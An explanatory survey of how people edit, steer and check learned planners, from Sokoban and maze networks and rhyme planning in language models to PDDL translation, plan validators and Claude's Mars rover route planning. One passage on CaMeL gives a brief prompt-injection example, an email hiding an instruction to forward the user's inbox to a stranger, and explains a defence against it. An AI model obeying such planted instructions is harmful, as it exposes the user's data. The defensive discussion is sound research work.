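They built 200 levels with a short and a long path from the player to the boxes. They marked the squares of the short path "never" and marked the first square of the long path with the direction that led onto it. In another 200 levels they did the same for a box with a short and a long route to its target. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. In the published examples, the decoded plan usually changed to match the edit, which suggests that the edits worked by altering the plan and not just the next move.

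The edits had to be the right strength, because weak ones had little effect and strong ones pushed the activations into states that had not occurred in training. Marking more squares along the long route helped weak edits and hurt strong ones. Success also depended on the layer, in a way an operator could not have predicted from the meaning of the arrows. In the corridor levels, edits to the player's direction on the second layer were highly successful, but edits to the box's direction on that layer did no better than random ones. The box edits worked much better on the third layer.

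Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a stricter test on a network of the same type. They used difficult levels and tried to change any step of the plan, not only a prepared choice between two routes. Their edit raised the probe's score for the wanted direction to a set level α, changing the activations *h* as little as possible:

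*h*′ = *h* + *w* × max(0, α − *w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. A box went the chosen way 49.3% of the time. The edits often failed when the chosen direction would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it would later need to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

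This is a little like MAPGEN rejecting an impossible move, but MAPGEN's users could see the rejection. Someone editing the network would see only that the box had gone somewhere else, and could not tell whether the edit was unwise or merely too weak. The edits also did not last. When the researchers stopped applying a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. That is useful in a puzzle, but an operator may have a reason for choosing the longer route that the network has no information about.

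The two teams agree that the network has a plan, but for a time they differed on how it chooses one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of value that the network used to compare complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one activation for every square. The team inspected them all and found that 59 store paths. For instance, one channel is high on a square if a box will move down from there. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time. Others put negative values at obstacles, and these values travel back along the path and erase it. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

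Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The path channels also worked better for editing the policy than the probes, which had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

| Edit | Source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Send the player by a longer path, in specially built levels | Bush and colleagues | 90% to 99%, depending on the layer (random edits: 28% to 34%) |
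| Send a box by a longer route, in specially built levels | Bush and colleagues | 56% to 81% (random edits: 4% to 32%) |
| Change a box's direction with a probe, in hard levels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 49.3% on average, 82.5% for any alternative direction |
| Change the player's direction with a probe, in hard levels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1% on average, 20.7% for any alternative direction |
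| Change a box's direction through the path channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 86.3% for any alternative direction |
| Change the player's direction through the path channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 53.2% for any alternative direction |

The player's channels scored lower partly because they affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when the player was pushing one.

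"A box will move down from here" is about as clear as an entry in Remote Agent's plan, so these edits come close to having a known meaning. Getting this far took three papers on a network with about 1.3 million weights, in which every activation corresponds to a place on the game board. The 2025 team still could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general agent in a general environment learns to plan.

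### Moving the target in a maze

A policy may also have a goal that someone could edit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, though nobody had written down either goal. The choice depended partly on how close the cheese was. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

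About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels had high activations at the cheese's position. Setting a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to +5.5 at another position often made the network go there instead of to the real cheese.

The team measured success as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. On small mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with these probabilities, the network is unlikely to follow a long path exactly. At 0.647 per move, it would complete a ten-step path without a detour about 1% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). The averages also combine very different results, because targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

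Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit to the activations, so the network must have had other, undiscovered ways of tracking the cheese. The 11 channels also carried more than the cheese's position. If they had carried only that, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place would not have changed the most likely move at the point of choice, but it did in 11% of mazes. The move changed in 40% of mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place.

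Remote Agent's operators knew that the mission profile contained every goal they had sent. Editing the maze network changes part of one goal but leaves the network's tendency to move towards the corner in place.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found *features*, patterns of activation that stand for a concept, for both "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

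When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model was more likely to end with "habit", and it changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also inject an unrelated word such as "green", which changed the ending of the carrot couplet only when they injected it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time.

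Even in the published successes, the edit did not always preserve rhyme or sense. After a line ending in "light", one continues "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is good English but no longer rhymes. A planner given both the rhyme and the chosen word as constraints would have reported a conflict, but the model dropped the rhyme. A poem about a bot ends with the bot having tried to be "helpful and green". One example given as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

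Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence came from a few examples in one proprietary model, so outsiders could not reproduce it. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In all of them, an edit at the end of the first line could change the rhyme. In most, the edited poems hit the new rhyme about as often as unedited poems hit the original one.

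They also tested whether the edit had changed the middle of the line to suit the new ending. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the unedited model to finish what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model often supplies a word with the planned rhyme, the earlier words must have been leading up to it. By this test, edited lines led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to theirs.

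*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a less clear result from editing selected features in Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, the edit changed the rhyme and the words before it, but those words did not necessarily suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers gave the model the edited line but stopped applying the edit, it returned to the original rhyme up to about 60% of the time. The two teams' different editing methods may explain the disagreement. The Qwen-3 edit resembles rescheduling a picture in a rover's plan without rescheduling the heating that has to come before it.

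### Steering with examples

The method that Maar and colleagues used is a common form of steering. Researchers collect examples of two contrasting kinds, such as first lines that rhyme with "sick" and first lines that rhyme with "pain". They run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer and one position. The *steering vector* is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by a strength *m*:

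*v* = *m* × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

While the model processes a new line, they add the vector to its activations there:

*h*′ = *h* + *v*

Maar and colleagues used *m* = 1.5, because they found that a slightly larger vector made up for errors in estimating it. They had 85 training lines for each rhyme, and for each model and pair of rhymes they chose the layer and position that worked best. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. With two invented ones, the arithmetic looks like this:

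| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average for lines rhyming with "sick" | 2 | 3 |
| Average for lines rhyming with "pain" | 6 | 4 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 |
| Steering vector (difference × 1.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| New line ending in "brick", before steering | 1 | 3 |
| The same line after steering | 7 | 4.5 |

This calculation does not separate the rhyme from other differences between the two sets. If the "pain" lines were also sadder, the second activation might represent sadness as well as the rhyme. The steered poem would then be gloomier as well as having a new rhyme, even though the operator labelled the edit "change the rhyme".

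Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found such problems in practice in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For some concepts, steering's success on a given input depended substantially on spurious biases. Many vectors still worked on new kinds of prompts, but several stopped working after reasonable changes in wording. They concluded that steering can work well in the right circumstances, but that many technical difficulties make it hard to use robustly at scale.

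*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found two statistical predictors of whether a steering vector will work. One is how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of example separate. The other is whether the activation differences between paired examples point the same way as their average. If one pair differs by (4, 0) and another by (−2, 0), the average is (1, 0), which looks usable, but the second pair points the opposite way. Engineers can calculate both measures before they use a vector, so the measures are a modest equivalent of a planner's consistency check. They predict how reliable the vector will be in general, but they can't show whether a particular edit will work on a particular prompt.

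As with probes for beliefs, decoding the coming rhyme at some position does not prove that the model uses it there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a position as a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme substantially redirects the output. In the Sokoban network, the 2024 probe for the player's direction had an F1 score of 0.72, but intervening with it changed the player's move only 7.1% of the time.

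Many researchers had hoped for better control from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, each ideally with one meaning. An operator could then pick "rabbit" from a list and strengthen that feature. But in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders.

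Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name features, the features performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the earlier trouble came partly from how features were chosen and named. Their main claim, however, is near-parity with LoRA, not with prompting. An operator also has to trust the label, since a feature wrongly named "rabbit" would mislead them.

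### Asking in plain language

Instructions are by far the most common way to change what a language model does. An operator who types "Don't photograph anything before 9:00" needs no examples, access to activations or training, and anyone on the team can read the edit. The strong result for prompting in *AxBench* suggests that the operator loses little by trying instructions first. Instructions don't work on a policy like InnoCube's, which takes no text input.

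How often a model follows an instruction depends on the model and the request. Rhyming gives a rough measure because a program can check it. When *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* had Qwen-3 models complete couplets, the 14-billion-weight model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. Maar and colleagues found that larger models rhymed more consistently, and that models trained to follow instructions rhymed better than those without that training. The largest current models probably do much better. The closest figure for agents is from He and colleagues' plan-editing experiment, where about a third of the runs with a top-quality written plan still ended in the wrong result.

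Even an agent that follows a rule on nearly every command may well break it at some point in a long task. If it complied on 99% of its commands, and each command were independent, it would get through 200 commands without a breach only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134).

An enforced constraint works whether or not the model complies. If a language model had run Earth Observing-1, an instruction to keep to the Hyperion instrument's time limit would have made a breach less likely, while the flight software's timer would have ended any breach whatever the model did. Programmers can also enforce constraints on text. Maar and colleagues distinguish steering from *constrained generation*, in which a program limits what the model may write, for example to words with the right sound. The drawback is that the model may have to use a clumsy word or stop without an answer.

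Language models also have no fixed procedure for impossible requests. Suppose an operator asks for three pictures at least 30 minutes apart, all starting between 14:10 and 15:00. The first and last have to start at least 60 minutes apart, but the window is only 50 minutes long. A planner would fail to find a schedule, and MAPGEN could show which constraints conflicted. A language model might identify the conflict, or it might produce a neat schedule with two pictures 20 minutes apart, so the operator has to check the times herself or with a program.

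An operator can easily delete an instruction, but the model may already have written plans or notes that reflect it. Unless the operator removes those too, the model will still read them before its next action.

### Rewriting the weights

Steering has to be applied each time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights affects every later run. Researchers have changed weights to replace individual facts, for example to make a model place a landmark in a different city. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that a layer's importance for recalling a fact did not predict how well an edit there would work, so finding the layers that matter most for recall, though a natural first step, gives little guidance on where to edit.

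Weight edits are also hard to confine. Someone who learns that a landmark has moved will also revise their beliefs about which country it is in and which station is nearest. After editing a model, an engineer has to test whether its related answers have changed to match, and whether unrelated answers have changed.

The Sokoban network is a more encouraging case. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls), and long paths faded before they were complete. When the 2025 team multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This was a meaningful edit, like one an engineer might make to a formula, and the team could make it only after working out a good part of the mechanism, including what those weights did.

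### Which guarantees each method provides

| Method | Known meaning | Limited effect | Check before use | Refusal of impossible requests | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a plan | Yes | Mostly, as constraints decide what else moves | Yes, against the planner's model | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Editing a Sokoban path | Yes, for the channels researchers have labelled | No guarantee | None | Some bad edits fail, without a warning | Yes, by stopping the edit |
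| Moving the maze target | Partly, since other goals remain | No guarantee | None | Distant targets often fail, without a warning | Yes, by stopping the edit |
| Steering a language model | Approximate, and dependent on the examples or labels | No, as it can change other qualities of the text | Partial, from statistics on the examples | No | Yes, by stopping the edit |
| Giving an instruction | Clear to people, though the model may not follow it | No guarantee | Only if a separate program does it | Unreliable | Mostly, though earlier text may remain |
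| Changing weights | Seldom | No guarantee | Only by testing | No | Yes, from a saved copy |

All of these methods allow an operator to withdraw an edit, but this is more useful in a simulator than in operation, because it does not reverse actions the policy has already taken, such as pushing a box against a wall. None of the methods for editing learned policies reliably rejects a bad edit. Engineers can partly compensate by testing an edit on a copy of the policy first, as the Sokoban study in effect did with thousands of positions. They would then know how often that kind of edit works, whereas MAPGEN's users knew whether the particular edit they were making worked.

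The maze experiment also suggests editing a policy's inputs instead of its activations. Moving the cheese retargeted the network more effectively than changing its activations, and it required no knowledge of the 11 channels. InnoCube's target direction is already such an input. If designers know in advance what else operators will want to change, they can make those quantities inputs too and train the policy to respond to them. Operators would then need to edit the network's internals only for unforeseen changes.

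## Can a learned model write plans that people and programs can check?

Engineers can have a learned model write plans in a formal language instead of controlling a machine directly. A separate program then checks the plan, carries it out, or does both. Because this program acts only on the written plan, the machine has to follow it, whereas a model may not follow its own chain of thought. However, someone has to write the checking program, and it can only catch violations of the rules they put in it.

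### Translating a request for a planner

Planning researchers usually describe problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* lists the available actions, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. A *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A *classical planner* takes both files as input.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had the language model GPT-4 write only the problem file. A person had already written the domain file. In one demonstration, a home robot had to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can that was on the side table. GPT-4 translated the goal as:

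(at mustard-bottle pantry) and (at soup-can recycle-bin)

The planner had the robot carry the bottle to the side table, put it down, throw away the can, and pick the bottle up again on the way to the pantry, for a total travel distance of 22. When GPT-4 planned without the planner, it took the bottle to the pantry first and came back for the can, for a total of 31.

The team also tested both methods on 20 problems in each of seven domains. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method found a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

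| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

These results depended on including one example of a translated problem in the prompt. Without it, GPT-4 combined with the planner solved no problems. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a condition called "empty" and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

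Most of the remaining failures were also mistakes in the problem file. In the tile-painting domain, for example, GPT-4 left out the connections between tiles, so the planner could not find a solution. Errors like this waste time but do little harm, because operators discover them before the robot moves.

### Proposing a plan and criticising it

A language model can also write the plan and leave the checking to other software. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop in which the model proposes a plan, programs called critics check it, and the model tries again with the problems they find added to its prompt. Some critics test hard requirements, such as timing and resources, and the loop accepts a plan only if it passes all of these tests. Other critics judge style, and these can be language models.

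Liu and colleagues published a failed GPT-4 plan that shows what a critic could contribute. Five numbered blocks are stacked in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 from bottom to top. The goal is to put block 1 on 2, block 4 on 1, and block 3 on 5. No block can have two blocks directly on top of it.

| GPT-4's step | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Move 5 to the table | Yes |
| Move 3 onto 5 | Yes |
| Move 4 to the table | Yes |
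| Move 2 onto 5 | No, because 3 is already on 5 |
| Move 1 onto 2 | Not reached |
| Move 4 onto 1 | Not reached |

VAL, a standard program for checking PDDL plans, would reject the fourth step. If the model moved block 2 to the table instead, the rest of its plan would work.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, the best model they had tested, produced a correct plan only about 12% of the time on its own. With VAL as the critic, success rose to 82% on block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and to 70% on delivery problems. It reached only about 10% on block-stacking problems where the names of the actions and objects were disguised. Even on these problems, every plan the loop returned was correct by VAL's rules. The rest ended without a plan, which is much safer than ending with a wrong one.

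The critic has to be separate from the language model. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to a colouring puzzle, it did worse than with no criticism, because it rejected correct answers it had already found.

The loop suits problems that are hard to state in PDDL, such as travel requests with budgets and a preference for variety. On one travel benchmark, it improved the success rate about sixfold over a baseline of 0.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would still leave more than nine trips in ten unplanned. Each round also requires another run of the model, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can need orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can solve. An exhaustive planner can also prove that no plan exists, whereas a loop that runs out of rounds only shows that the model did not find one.

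### How well newer models plan

Some language models can now plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models the PDDL files and no tools, and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. They then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

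| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain where LAMA solved 15, but in a domain about rovers it solved only 16 of 45, compared with 34 for LAMA. The classical planners typically took seconds on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors.

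Operators still need a separate checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the problems, and without VAL someone would have to work out which of its plans were valid. The problems did not involve time or numerical resources, which are central to a day of rover operations. Since the models received their goals in PDDL, the test does not measure how well they translate requests into PDDL.

### Committing to a plan before acting

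An agent that chooses each command after reading the last reply can change course because of anything it reads, including instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with this by having a language model write a short program from the user's request alone. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for the date in Ana's latest email. The program has three steps: find the email, extract the date, and book the room. A second language model, which can't use tools, reads the email and returns the date. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no step for that.

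The plan limits what the email can affect, but a false date would still cause a wrong booking. Committing to a plan early also makes the agent less flexible. If Ana suggests two dates, the program has no step for asking her which she prefers. A fixed plan does not ensure the agent fills in each step correctly, as He and colleagues found with editable plans.

### Turning a trained policy into a decision tree

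Engineers can also start with a trained policy and convert it into something readable. In *distillation*, they train a simple policy to imitate a complicated one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in 2018 with VIPER, an algorithm that turns a neural network's policy into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for the rover's camera heater might be:

- Is a picture due within 30 minutes? If not, keep the heater off.
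- If a picture is due, is the camera colder than −10 °C? If so, turn the heater on. Otherwise, keep it off.

A tree that copies the network's past choices may still go wrong, because its small mistakes lead to situations the network never encountered. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the situations it reaches, checks what the network would have done in each, and refits the tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm. For example, leaving the heater off for a minute matters more just before the picture than half an hour earlier.

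Engineers can read every branch of a decision tree or have a program check them all. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong never loses. They also proved the stability of a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. The inputs in these tasks were a few meaningful numbers, such as positions and speeds. InnoCube's network has 39 inputs and returns smoothly varying torques, so a tree that imitated it closely would probably need too many branches for anyone to read.

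Editing the tree changes the system's behavior only if the tree replaces the network rather than just explaining it. Even then, the tree contains rules for the current moment and no list of future actions, so operators would have to work out for themselves when the picture will be taken.

Some later researchers have skipped training a policy. In 2023, Silver and colleagues had GPT-4 write Python programs that each produced plans for a whole family of PDDL problems.

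### Two drives on Mars

A language model planned two drives that the rover Perseverance made on Mars in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the team gave Anthropic's Claude models orbital images and data on the slope of the terrain. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with *waypoints*, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers have planned routes with waypoints for 28 years, usually placing them no more than 100 metres apart.

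Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the company's account of its own product, describes in more detail how Claude wrote the plan. JPL's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based format that engineers originally developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission. It built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. Neither organisation reports whether the self-criticism improved the route.

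The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, to check that they were compatible with its flight software. JPL says this involved verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's position and any hazards along the route.

The engineers also reviewed the plans, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route more precisely. Claude had not seen those images, although JPL says it used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on.

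Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's description of the route as planned "without the input of human route planners" is too strong for the second drive, because the mission's drivers determined the first part of that route from the rover's own pictures, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. The rover's self-driving software then chose its path between waypoints, but only inside marked areas called "keep-in zones".

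A NASA map of the second drive has seven waypoints, and the rover's actual track NASA describes as very closely matching the planned one. Drivers could also replay the drive in a tool called Caspian. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, Caspian shows the paths the rover considered from moment to moment and why it chose one over the others. (The rover's separate onboard planner, which Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe, makes decisions about scheduling, not waypoints.)

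These were favourable conditions for checking a learned model's plan, because the plan was short and in a language the team already used, and the reviewers had pictures that Claude lacked. Two drives are too few to estimate how often Claude would propose a bad route. The accounts do not include the routes human drivers drew for the same ground, or the number of drafts engineers discarded. Anthropic reports the engineers' forecast that Claude will halve route-planning time, not a measured saving. In October 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), by JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, still described generative AI on long routes as something the team was exploring.

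### A valid plan for the wrong goal

A checker tests a plan against the formal goal, so it can't catch a goal that someone has translated incorrectly. Suppose a scientist asks a rover to photograph a rock before brushing the dust off it. A language model translates the goal as:

photographed(rock) and brushed(rock)

Each part is correct, but the word "before" has disappeared. The rover's rules allow it to brush a rock whenever its arm is in place, and to take a picture whenever the camera is warm. The arm is already in place, and the planner returns this plan:

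| Step | Condition it requires | Is the condition met? | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush the rock | Arm in place | Yes | Rock brushed |
| Warm the camera | None | Yes | Camera warm |
| Photograph the rock | Camera warm | Yes | Rock photographed |

VAL would accept this plan because every step is allowed and the goal is true at the end. No shorter plan exists. But the scientist wanted a picture of the dust, and the plan brushes it off before taking the picture. Warming the camera, taking the picture and then brushing the rock would also take three steps, so searching for the shortest plan does not favor the order she wanted.

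The scientist would probably notice the mistake in a three-step plan, but perhaps not in a 200-step one. Translating the formal goal back into English would not help much, since "photograph and brush the rock" sounds like what she asked for. She could instead write a deliberately wrong plan that brushes the rock first, and run it through the checker. If the checker accepts it, the goal needs fixing. Some versions of PDDL can express the missing order directly.

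Such errors were common in Planetarium, the one large benchmark of translation from this period. When Zuo and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o in 2024, a planner could solve most of the problem files the model wrote, but only a minority matched the problem described in the text. Newer models probably translate better, but whether a planner finds a plan is a poor measure of translation, because it can solve a wrong goal as easily as the right one.

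### What else the checker leaves open

Checking a plan does not show why the model chose it. When a classical planner finds the shortest plan, operators have at least one reason for it, because the rules permit nothing shorter. JPL's simulation could predict hazards on Claude's route, but it could not show why Claude had passed an outcrop on one side rather than the other. Operators could ask Claude, but its answer would have the same weaknesses as any other after-the-fact explanation.

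A formal plan also treats each step as something that either works or doesn't, even if a learned policy carries it out. Suppose the home robot used a neural network for grasping that succeeded 90% of the time. The planner's route requires three grasps, because the robot puts the bottle down and picks it up again. All three would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). GPT-4's longer route requires only two grasps, which would both succeed 81% of the time. The planner chose the best route for the costs it had, but someone who cared more about not dropping the bottle might prefer GPT-4's. Engineers can add failure rates to the planner's model if they have measured them.

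Supporters of language-model planning can fairly reply that classical planners also relied on hand-written models that could be wrong. Earth Observing-1, for example, had a mistaken rule about its transmitter's voltage, and a plan checked against that rule would have been just as wrong whether a person, a planner or a language model had written it. LLM+P still carries this risk because a human expert writes its domain file, and the translation adds another.

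Engineers test a domain file for months and reuse it, so a corrected rule carries over to every later plan. A problem file is new for each request, so no earlier testing has caught its errors. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model help experts write the domain file, which the experts would then review once.

People also find formal goals hard to write, as Remote Agent's team did with its mission profile. The relevant comparison is therefore between a language model's errors and those of the people who would otherwise write the same file, but none of these studies made it. Until someone makes it, engineers can reduce the risk by keeping the most serious limits outside the translated file, as Earth Observing-1's engineers did with the time limit on its Hyperion instrument.
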